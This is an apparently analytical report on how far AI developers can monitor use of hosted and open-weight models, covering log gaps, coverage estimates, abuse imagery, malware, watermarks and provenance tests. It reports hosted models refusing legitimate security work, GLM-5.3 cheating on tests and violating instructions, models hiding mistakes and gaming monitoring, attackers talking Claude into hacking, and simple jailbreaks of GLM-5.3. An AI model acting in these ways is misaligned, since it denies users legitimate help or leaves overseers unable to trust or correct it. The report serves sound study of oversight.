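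Running a model privately appeals to many businesses because nobody else holds a log of their use. Nagle told Eastwood that a company can run an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, so its data never leaves its servers. A hospital, for example, has good reason to want this for its patient records.

Third-party hosts can monitor the logs they hold, but this doesn't show the developer how its model is being used. For example, Meta will not notice a fraudster using Llama through Together AI, even though Together AI may well do so.

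### Gaps in the logs of hosted models

Even on its own servers, a developer can't observe everything its model does. The most direct limit is a contract under which it stores nothing. OpenAI, for example, offers some business customers zero data retention, which means it discards each request after processing it. It can still filter requests as they arrive, so it may block someone who openly asks for malware, but it can't review them later. Suppose a developer discovers a phrase that gets past its filters. With ordinary logs, it can search the previous weeks for the phrase, find who used it and read what they did with the answers. Without stored requests, it can add the phrase to its filters but can't find out how many people had already used it.

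Developers also keep ordinary logs for only a limited time. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, which is long enough to investigate a burst of fraud. But if a harm takes a year to surface, the records of how it began will usually have been deleted.

Privacy rules limit what a developer can do with the logs it keeps. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies paste in unpublished financial accounts, so developers restrict which employees may read conversations and often let them open only those a filter has flagged. These restrictions are worth having, but they mean that a harm no filter recognises can go unnoticed in the logs because no one is allowed to open the conversation.

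When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may be unable to see any of the prompts or answers. Amazon rents out many companies' models through its Bedrock service, and said in its 2025 documentation that those companies had no access to customers' prompts or answers. Microsoft said the same about OpenAI's access to requests on Azure, and did its own monitoring for abuse. The cloud company may therefore monitor use in the developer's place, but with its own filters and priorities. If the same group misuses Claude through both Anthropic's API and Bedrock, neither company's log contains the whole pattern.

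The developer can still give the cloud company a patched model or require it to withdraw one, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed.

Some customers want still more separation. In 2024 Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet, and since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on machines in customers' own data centres, including disconnected ones. The weights stay secret in these cases, but the developer can observe little more of how the model is used than the publisher of an open-weight model can. An intelligence agency can presumably monitor its own staff, but it is unlikely to share the results with OpenAI.

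Finally, a company may hold a record and never look at it. OpenRouter sorted requests by subject using a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and answers, and the software read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Aubakirova and colleagues, who used the resulting categories, never saw the text at all. That was a sensible way to learn how many people use AI for programming, and it protected customers' privacy. It would be a hopeless way to find a small group of criminals. If they sent 40 requests, the chance that the sample included even one would be

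1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. With 1,000 requests the chance rises to about 92%, but an investigator would then typically have two or three of the thousand, which might look quite innocent on their own.

OpenAI and Anthropic do much better than this with their automated filters, but the filters screen for kinds of misuse that somebody anticipated. Detecting other harms depends on how much of the log a person or program examines without looking for a predefined kind of misuse, and no large developer publishes that figure.

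### Calculating coverage

To calculate coverage, multiply each class's share of use by the fraction of that use visible to the developer, and add the results:

C = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ

Here C is coverage, sᵢ is the share of all use in class i, and vᵢ is the fraction of that class that the developer can see. The shares sᵢ add to 1. The same formula gives coverage of harmful use if the sᵢ are shares of harmful use instead, and those shares may be very different.

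The share of requests a developer can see depends on what counts as visible. A live filter can check requests made under a zero-retention contract, but the developer can't search them later. For these requests, a developer could reasonably enter 100% for live filtering and 0% for later search. In the example below, a request is visible if the developer can store it and search it later, whether or not anyone does.

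The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 70% of use is hosted, that developers can see 90% of it, and that they see none of the rest. Coverage is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Splitting the same example into the four classes might give this:

| Where the model runs | Share of use (invented) | Visible to the developer (invented) | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | 60% | 95% | 57 points |
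| A cloud company that resells the model | 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| A third-party host | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Private machines | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 63% |

Better logging could raise the share of AI use that developers observe from 63% to at most 70%, even if it captured every hosted request, including those made under private contracts or through cloud resale. The share would rise more, by 10 points, if third-party hosts gave developers half of the data they see.

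The hosted share also matters more because it is so uncertain:

| Hosted share of use | 60% of it visible | 90% visible | 100% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 63% | 70% |
| 90% | 54% | 81% | 90% |

The formula multiplies its two inputs, so a proportional change in either has the same effect on coverage. But the hosted share is less certain. A developer knows roughly how many of its customers have zero-retention contracts and could publish the figure, whereas nobody knows whether the hosted share of the world's tokens is nearer 30% or 90%. If developers can observe 90% of hosted tokens, coverage is 27% at the lower share and 81% at the higher.

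Real data from a single gateway can give answers almost as far apart. In Vercel's figures for August 2026, closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending. If developers can see 90% of closed-model use and none of the open-weight use, coverage is 40% by tokens (0.44 × 0.9) and 77% by spending (0.86 × 0.9). But Vercel's July method counted only open-weight models that their own developers served. If the August figures used the same method, and those developers could also see 90% of use, coverage was 90% by either measure. Switching from tokens to spending raises the first estimate by 37 points, while changing the assumption about who ran the open-weight models raises the token estimate by 50.

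The last figure, 90%, gives the same weight to DeepSeek's logs as to OpenAI's. For the argument from monitoring, the logs are equally useful only if DeepSeek looks for the same harms as OpenAI and acts on them. Coverage measures what developers could observe, so it is an upper limit on what they do observe.

The coverage figure also combines logs that nobody can read as a whole. In April 2026, Vercel's heaviest users, teams that send more than 10 million requests a month, regularly used 35 different models on average. Most were doing ordinary work and picking the cheapest model for each step. Someone who split a crime among several models in the same way would leave a few harmless-looking requests with each developer, and each request would count towards coverage.

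## Does harm concentrate in models that no developer can watch?

Some kinds of harm do concentrate in models that no developer can watch. People who make sexual images of children with AI mainly use modified open-weight models, often on their own computers. Hackers and propagandists have often used hosted models even though the companies running them keep logs, but nobody knows how much more they do with models that aren't monitored.

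### The displacement argument

Someone planning a fraud may care much more than someone looking for a soup recipe about whether a company keeps their requests, and can choose a model whose developer will never see them. If many people planning harm do this, developers will observe a smaller share of harmful use than of all use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives "unmonitorable misuse" as one reason why countries share an interest in managing the risks of open-weight models.

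In the earlier invented example, 70% of all use was hosted and coverage was 63%. Suppose that only 30% of harmful use is hosted and developers can still see 90% of it. The coverage formula then gives

C (harmful use) = 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

These figures imply that harmful users strongly prefer unmonitored models. Their odds of choosing one are 70 to 30, about 5.4 times the odds for users in general, which are 30 to 70. That's plausible for somebody who risks prison but much less so for a student cheating on an essay. The 90% may also be too high, because people who know they are breaking the rules tend to spread their requests over several accounts.

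Better monitoring can drive people away from hosted models. Suppose half of harmful use is hosted and developers can see 60% of that half, so coverage is 30%. If they improve their logging until they can see 90%, but enough people leave that the hosted share drops to 30%, coverage falls to 27%. The new logging may still have been worthwhile, because some of those who left will have settled for a worse model and others will have given up, which coverage doesn't measure.

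The argument assumes that the person expects the developer to notice, minds if it does, and has an alternative good enough for the job. These assumptions hold for some crimes much better than for others.

### Abuse images

The reasons to use a model that no developer can watch are strongest for people who make sexual images of children. Possessing such images is a serious crime in many countries, so a company's logs could help to convict the person who made them. Image generators can also run on a home computer, and even older models are capable enough.

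The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds these images online and works to get them removed. In 2023 it examined a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month, though not all of them were illegal. It warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where no one could detect it. Casper and colleagues, citing later IWF work, say that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this material.

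This evidence is better than most because the IWF looks for the images themselves and can find one whichever model made it. Identifying the model is harder. A hosted service can add a hidden watermark to every image, but someone running a generator at home can omit or remove it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore rely partly on what offenders tell one another about their tools.

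*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. Those totals don't show how many images came from open-weight models, and some probably came from a hosted model. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's developer, xAI, ran the model on its own service and tightened the rules only after a public outcry.

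The Grok case shows that people may also use a hosted model for this kind of harm if its safeguards are weak, at least while they think nobody will punish them. But xAI could restrict Grok for everyone once it decided to act, whereas nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on offenders' computers.

### Malware and models without safeguards

The evidence on malware is thinner and more mixed. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that ran on a victim's computer and used an AI model to generate its commands. The team linked it to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, but the malware reached it through Hugging Face's online service. Alibaba couldn't see the requests, but the service could have kept a record of them.

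A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. In November 2025 Google described experimental malware that used Google's hosted model, Gemini, to rewrite the malware's code. Chatbots sold to criminals also use both open-weight and hosted models. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, another security company, examined two in 2025 and found that one ran on an open-weight model from Mistral and the other on Grok.

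There are far more modified models than known cases of malware that uses them. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated users as the greater concern. Skill matters less once modified models are published, because anyone can use them.

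However, this is evidence of supply. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Novelists, security testers and people tired of refusals may all want such a model. Some of the models are advertised for offensive hacking, but companies also pay people to attack their systems to find weaknesses. Nobody has measured what share of the downloads leads to a crime.

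Monitored services can also push honest people towards open-weight models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help its author's team with security work, including a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. Hugging Face had a similar experience while responding to an accidental cyberattack that came from OpenAI, and used the open-weight GLM-5.2 for its defence. Moving to an unmonitored model is therefore poor evidence of bad intent.

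A hacker who switches to an open-weight model now gives up less capability than before. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model also produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

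### Attackers who stay on hosted models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

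A state-backed group that could surely have afforded to run an open-weight model used Claude instead, probably because Claude was better at long tasks and came with software for carrying them out. AISI has found in every comparison since 2023 that the most capable models for hacking were hosted.

The group also had little to fear from being noticed by Anthropic. It lost some accounts, which it could replace, and American police were unlikely to arrest anyone. This low risk may explain why state hackers stay on hosted models while people who make abuse images avoid them. The Russian and Iranian propagandists whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 were in much the same position as the group.

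The pattern extends to crimes where secrecy would seem essential. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it emerged that somebody had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. This case is a reason not to assume that everyone with a dangerous purpose will choose a private model, but it doesn't prove that terrorists ignore the risk of detection, since the user may have been careless or doing legitimate research that looked alarming.

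Older cases are also a weak guide to what attackers will do now, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed models in hacking ability since the espionage group chose Claude in 2025. Lower costs may also draw some attackers to open-weight models even if they don't care about logs. GLM-5.2 rivals Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at roughly half the cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Government tests found a larger gap in hacking ability, however.

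In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that models that criminals can run privately matter more than stronger models that a company controls. Cybercrime involves many specialists, such as people who break into networks and people who sell that access to others. No single task holds most of them back, so a private agent that is fairly good at everything could help them all. This is a sensible prediction, but Saxe illustrates it with two cases from Anthropic's reports in which the attackers used Claude, which Anthropic controls: the espionage campaign and an earlier series of data thefts for extortion.

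### Why known cases can't settle the matter

Saxe had to use examples from Claude because Anthropic had logs to write about. When a hacker uses a private model, the victim may find the stolen data and the malicious code but will seldom learn which model helped, if any did. Known cases will therefore overstate the share of misuse that happens on hosted models. The size of this bias is easy to underestimate, as some invented numbers show:

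| Where the model runs | Harmful operations | Share that investigators find and link to a model | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Where its developer can't see | 700 | 4% | 28 |

Here 70% of the harm involves models their developers can't watch, but 84% of the known cases involve hosted models. A reader who relied on the published cases would wrongly conclude that displacement hardly happens.

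A smaller bias runs in the other direction. Anyone can count the models without safeguards on Hugging Face, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can count how often people get past ChatGPT's or Claude's refusals, and they publish little about it. Open-weight models can therefore look worse in news reports, which rely on what outsiders can see, and better in developers' threat reports.

Some misuse also involves both open-weight and closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, and that these flaws are harder to find through a monitored service. Such an attacker would prepare mostly in private and appear in the closed model's logs only at the end.

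According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because people would have noticed large numbers of hospitals and banks going offline even if they couldn't name the model responsible. But it is much weaker evidence that criminals aren't using GLM-5.3, since a somewhat faster or cheaper break-in looks like any other break-in.

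The worst harms have not happened yet, so there is no record of them to study. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a hypothetical attack. Tests of models provide only some of the missing evidence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes how the group Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to questions about terrorist misuse. Each test was a single question without a follow-up, so it measured what models will answer, not which model a terrorist would choose.

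### How much a release adds

Even if criminals use an open-weight model, its release may not have made much difference, because they might have done the same thing with another model or a search engine. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing this marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
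2. Estimate how large that threat is without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse, compared with both closed models and older tools such as search engines.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Most of the studies they reviewed skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that an open-weight model gives information about a dangerous germ without checking whether the same information is in a library. *Guardrails Under Test* uses the related idea of uplift, which is how much an answer helps someone do something they couldn't otherwise have done, or do it more quickly or reliably. A wrong answer gives no uplift, even if it sounds confident.

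Measuring the risk that a release adds is useful, but the result depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose a new open-weight model is as good at hacking as a hosted model that has been available for six months. Compared with that hosted model, the release seems to add nothing. But a criminal who avoids hosted models because they keep logs didn't have that ability before. For that person, the right comparison is with the best open-weight model already available. The more misuse moves from hosted to open-weight models, the more a comparison with hosted models understates the risk.

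Small increases can also add up. Suppose a developer publishes a new open-weight model only if it raises some risk by no more than 5% above the level that existing models have already created. If a different company does this each month for two years, the risk becomes

1.05²⁴ ≈ 3.2

times its original level, though every release passed the test. Each company can truthfully say that it added very little. Z.ai can point to Moonshot's latest model, and Moonshot can point to Z.ai's next one.

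The calculation assumes that each increase lasts and that nothing else changes. But defences also improve, sometimes with the help of the same models. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Some harms also level off, since a propagandist who can already produce fluent Spanish gains little from a model that writes better. Accumulated increases are more worrying in areas such as weapons design, where each improvement may allow a few more people to complete a weapon. A sensible test would compare each new release both with the models already available and with the situation a year or two earlier.

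### Harm that nobody intends

People who cause harm by accident aren't trying to avoid monitoring, so the displacement argument doesn't apply to them. A doctor who gets a wrong dose from an AI model chose that model for ordinary reasons such as price or privacy. Coverage of accidental harm should be closer to coverage of ordinary use, which was 63% in the invented example. It will be lower in hospitals and other places that often run models privately.

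Some accidents are more likely with open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm and uses an ordinary dataset. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products may not think to test whether the model still responds properly to a suicidal customer.

Rare faults are especially hard to notice without central logs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million requests. If its developer handles 10 million requests a day, the fault occurs about ten times a day, and someone studying the logs could find the pattern within a week. If 1,000 companies instead run their own copies, each handling 10,000 requests a day, the fault still occurs about ten times a day overall, but each company sees it about once every 100 days and will probably dismiss it as a fluke.

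The same problem applies when training has given a model goals its developer didn't intend. Such a model might behave well in short tests and hide its mistakes during long jobs that nobody checks. Outsiders can find some of these faults after release. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model cheated and violated its instructions. Open weights make such tests easier because researchers don't need the developer's permission, but people had already downloaded GLM-5.3 by the time these results were published.

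### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues don't list this among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release has this effect, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the answer because it publishes the GLM models.

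There is a reasonable case for their position. Companies that make hosted models usually have the most capable models first, so dangerous aims might appear there months before anyone could download a comparable model. The accidental attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI, not from a hobbyist with downloaded weights. The largest open-weight models also need expensive machines, which limits where an uncontrolled copy could run.

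Critics reply that one would expect a lack of evidence when nobody is collecting it. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff who look for signs of misbehaviour, whereas someone running a downloaded model may take no precautions and tell nobody if it goes wrong. Earlier experience with hosted models may not help much. GLM-5.3 has different weights and training from Claude, so it can have faults that Claude never had.

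Part of the disagreement comes from combining two questions. The first is whether open release makes a model more likely to act against its users' wishes, and Tse and colleagues are right that there is little evidence on this. The second is how long the failure would last. We can answer that without an incident, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours but can't withdraw published weights at all. Tse and colleagues come close to this conclusion in their own framework, where they warn that flaws in a shared open-weight model, including an ability to "game post-deployment monitoring", can spread to many applications, and that fixes work only if people adopt them. A model deceiving the people who monitor it is a standard example of how loss of control might begin, so the decision to leave the subject out is hard to defend.

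## Who else can detect harm from open-weight models?

Several other groups can see some of what the developer of an open-weight model can't. Companies that run the model for customers can see the most because they can keep logs. Model hubs know who uploaded a file, victims and journalists sometimes notice harm, and researchers can test the weights.

### Third-party hosts

A third-party host receives every prompt its customers send and returns every answer, so it can do nearly everything that OpenAI does with a hosted model, including filtering requests, banning accounts and replacing a faulty copy of the model. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main places left for checking customers' identities and monitoring use.

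Hosts differ a good deal in what customer data they keep. Fireworks stated in its 2025 documentation that it stored no prompts or answers for open models unless the customer agreed. OpenRouter has a setting that lets customers restrict their requests to hosts that retain none of this data. The setting protects honest customers' privacy, but fraudsters can use it too.

Bans also work less well for open-weight models than for closed ones. If Anthropic bans someone, they must open a new account or use a model other than Claude. But someone banned from using Kimi by one host can buy access to the same weights from another host the same day, and any trick for getting past the model's refusals will still work. The second host gets no warning unless the first shares what it found. Hosts rarely share such findings with each other, and few publish anything like OpenAI's threat reports, perhaps because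 customers don't want to hear that their host reads prompts.

### Hugging Face and its content policy

A hub such as Hugging Face sees much less than a host. It knows which account uploaded a model, what the files contain and how often people download them. It can delete the model's page and suspend the account, but it doesn't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy.

According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside summary by ConductAtlas, Hugging Face forbids anything illegal and all sexual material involving minors. People who upload a model that others could use to generate child abuse or pro-terror material must first take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face decides for itself when to remove a model.

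In practice, Hugging Face has relied heavily on outsiders to find violations. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced the models to Civitai, which had banned them under pressure from payment processors. Civitai's users had organised on the chat service Discord to copy them to Hugging Face before they disappeared. When Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* raised the problem, Hugging Face invited people to report such content. Transformer sent the company the addresses of every model in the article, and it removed only some of them.

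Enforcement has been uneven in other ways. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had taken down models that made the Chinese president sing but left up similar models of Joe Biden.

Hugging Face has a hard job. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of new models may arrive in a day, and that testing what each could do after further training is expensive. That is a fair excuse for missing a model with a misleading label, but not for leaving one up after a journalist has supplied its address.

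The company also has a better view of its Spaces, small apps that people can use on its website. In July 2026 WIRED reported on researchers who had tested some of them. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) says that seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards. A letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which 3% showed signs of checking outputs and none checked what users typed or uploaded. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was examining the findings. Outsiders found the problem by trying the tools, which Hugging Face could have done at any time.

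### Incident databases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of harm involving AI. Its entry on the fake nudes draws on press coverage, and AI wrote part of the entry. Such databases can collect cases from many countries and show that a kind of harm is spreading, but the people who run them can't block a user or withdraw a model.

They also depend on several things going right before a case reaches them. Suppose that victims notice half of all harmful operations, suspect AI in 40% of those, and identify the model in 20% of the cases where they suspect AI. These invented figures give

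0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%

so 96 of every 100 operations never appear under the right model's name. The share will be higher for fake nudes, which people recognise as AI-generated, and lower for a well-written phishing email, which looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

Identifying the model is often the hardest step. The OECD entry describes the software as image-editing tools on Hugging Face. A regulator would know whom to question from that description, but a developer would need to know which weights each tool used. Incident reports, like voluntary reports about medicines, also can't show how common a harm is.

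### Watermarks in text

Forensic methods can help identify the model when its name is missing. One method marks the text as the model writes it. A model often has several suitable next words and uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models instead pick using a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more closely than expected by chance.

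In an older kind of watermark, the key marks part of the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text should be about half green. A passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 is very probably marked, since fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages of that length would have at least that many. A passage with 13 out of 20 has the same proportion of green tokens, but about 13% of unmarked passages of that length would have at least 13.

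Watermark detection works poorly on short passages. Anthropic says that facts and computer code leave few free word choices to hold a watermark, and that a complete rewrite removes it. Each company also has its own key, so a fact-checker with a suspicious letter may have to try many detectors. An EU code of practice requires companies to adopt a way to share detection by February 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

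Anyone running an open-weight model can switch off this kind of watermark, because it belongs to the software that picks the words. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put the mark in the weights instead. They changed the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into a score for each token, so that it favours certain tokens depending on the meaning of the text so far. The developer publishes this version and keeps the original last layer private. To check a passage, it calculates

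Score = (1/T) Σₜ log [M(xₜ | cₜ) / O(xₜ | cₜ)]

where T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t and cₜ is the text before it. M is the probability that the marked model gives the token, and O is the original model's. A high score means that the marked model was much more likely to write the passage. This method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

Bakshi and colleagues detected at least 99% of marked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Even that error rate makes it hard to search the internet for a model's output. If 1,000 posts by the model are mixed with a million by people, the detector flags about 990 of the model's posts and 10,000 of the people's, so only 9% of the flagged posts are the model's. The method is much more useful for checking a few documents that investigators already suspect.

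People also modify open-weight models, which weakens the watermark. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection of another built-in watermark fell from 96% to 75% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It fell to 58% after the researchers merged the model with another. Further training can do more damage. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), researchers could detect a watermark only 17% of the time after 1,500 steps of training on mathematics, and the rival methods did worse.

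Few developers seem to have tried to make their open models traceable. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the documentation for ten of the most popular open models from 2025, although some developers may have used such methods without saying so.

### Traces of a distilled model

A watermark can also help a developer find models trained on its own model's answers. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 student models on watermarked mathematical reasoning from a single teacher model. They then asked each student new questions and calculated how training on the student's answers would change the weights of a small reference model.

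They repeated the calculation with the teacher's own answers, using the real key and a set of decoy keys not used in the students' training. If a student learned from the watermarked answers, its changes should resemble those for the real key more closely than those for the decoys. With 999 decoys, the real key would rank first by chance once in 1,000 tries.

At that error rate, the method detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method. This is a large improvement for a developer such as Anthropic, which previously had to rely on account data and on models mistakenly calling themselves Claude. However, the students had at most 8.2 billion weights, and further training on unmarked text can make detection harder.

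### Testing whether one model descends from another

Suppose a company claims to have built its chatbot's model itself, but Meta suspects the model is derived from Llama. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this that requires only the chatbot's answers.

The investigator sends both models the same random fragments of text and records the next token each one chooses. The fragments must leave the next word open, because nearly every model completes "To be or not to" in the same way. The similarity of the two models is the share of fragments on which they agree:

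μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

where T is the number of fragments. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the investigator measures how often the chatbot agrees with each of several control models that can't be its parent. The suspected parent has to beat all of them by more than luck would explain. For a control with similarity μᵢ, a standard test is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. If the chatbot agrees with Llama on 480 of 1,000 fragments and with the closest control on 300, z is about 8.3, which is overwhelming evidence. If it agrees with Llama on only 320, z is about 1, which could easily be chance. More controls give more opportunities for a lucky result, so Nikolić and colleagues use a correction that makes the test stricter.

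They tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 fragments, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran it on 176 other models and got better results. Their percentages work out to 146 of 160 true pairs found, with one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

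The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls in a varied collection of small models, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. Two medical models may resemble each other because they learned from similar textbooks, and only a comparison with another medical model will show that this is normal. In the original experiments, using more fragments also made the test slightly less precise because it began to detect these weaker resemblances.

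The test can't tell which model is the parent, because agreement is the same in both directions. Li and colleagues therefore compare the weights of both models with those of a third model from the same family. If training moved two derivatives equally far from the parent's weights in unrelated directions, the directions from the parent to the two derivatives are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from either derivative to the parent and to the other derivative are more similar, with a cosine of about 0.71. Of the two models being tested, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right for 95.3% of pairs.

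Descent tests have two larger gaps. First, they mostly assume that nobody is trying to fool them. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that a company could alter its model's answers to hide the resemblance, and *Stemma* (2026), which describes a newer test, makes a similar assumption. Second, the tests can miss distilled models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports a test of weights that correctly flagged all 69 related pairs among 21 models, but the test is designed to treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the two models' weights had different starting points.

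### A model's identity and its use

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. The comparison also shows the methods' main limit, since a fingerprint can identify who held a knife but not whether they used it to harm someone.

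If a bank and a gang of fraudsters both run Qwen, a descent test gives the same result for both. A watermark on a letter can show that Qwen probably wrote it, but not who asked for it or how many people received a copy. Anthropic's watermark omits information about the user, the organisation and the conversation to protect privacy.

Knowing which model a product is built on is still useful once someone has found a fault in that model. If researchers discover that a popular model gives a wrong drug dose, descent tests can help a hospital identify which of its products may have inherited the fault. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues, and existing methods don't handle merged models well. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting model hubs to adopt the tools.

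### Inferring private abuse from hosted models

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models use indirect signals to detect misuse. If people are using a hosted model to write a new kind of scam, for example, others are probably doing the same with open-weight models of similar ability. A developer can also watch for derivatives of its models on public sites and exchange warnings with other companies. Tse and colleagues admit that this won't fully make up for the lack of central monitoring, but expect it to reveal some kinds of misuse.

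The developer's own service is the best source of evidence of harm from an open-weight model. DeepSeek, for example, can study requests to the same weights that other people download, so an accidental fault that shows up in its logs will very likely occur elsewhere too.

The method is much worse at estimating the amount of deliberate abuse, because people who fear monitoring avoid the models that supply the data. In the earlier invented example, a developer would underestimate abuse of unmonitored models by a factor of about 5.4 if it assumed that people abused them at the same rate as hosted ones.

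Trends in a company's logs can be even more misleading. If OpenAI's bans push scammers to a downloaded model, OpenAI will see less abuse in its logs while abuse on private machines rises, so the problem will seem to be shrinking.

Some abuse of open-weight models also has no equivalent on hosted services. Offenders can train an image generator on photographs of a particular child, which a reputable service won't let them do. Someone using a model that doesn't refuse requests can ask for malware directly, so the disguised requests in a hosted model's logs are a poor guide to what that person types.

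### What outsiders can find in the weights

Anyone can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer for permission. A researcher can keep the exact file, repeat an experiment a year later and let a critic run it too. With a hosted model, the company can change the model halfway through a study, close the researcher's account or filter the answers the study depends on.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported on tests of DeepSeek-R1. It ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results. CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs and sometimes added an irrelevant political detail to the prompt. Without such details, about 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27% did. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was an unintended side effect of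 training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

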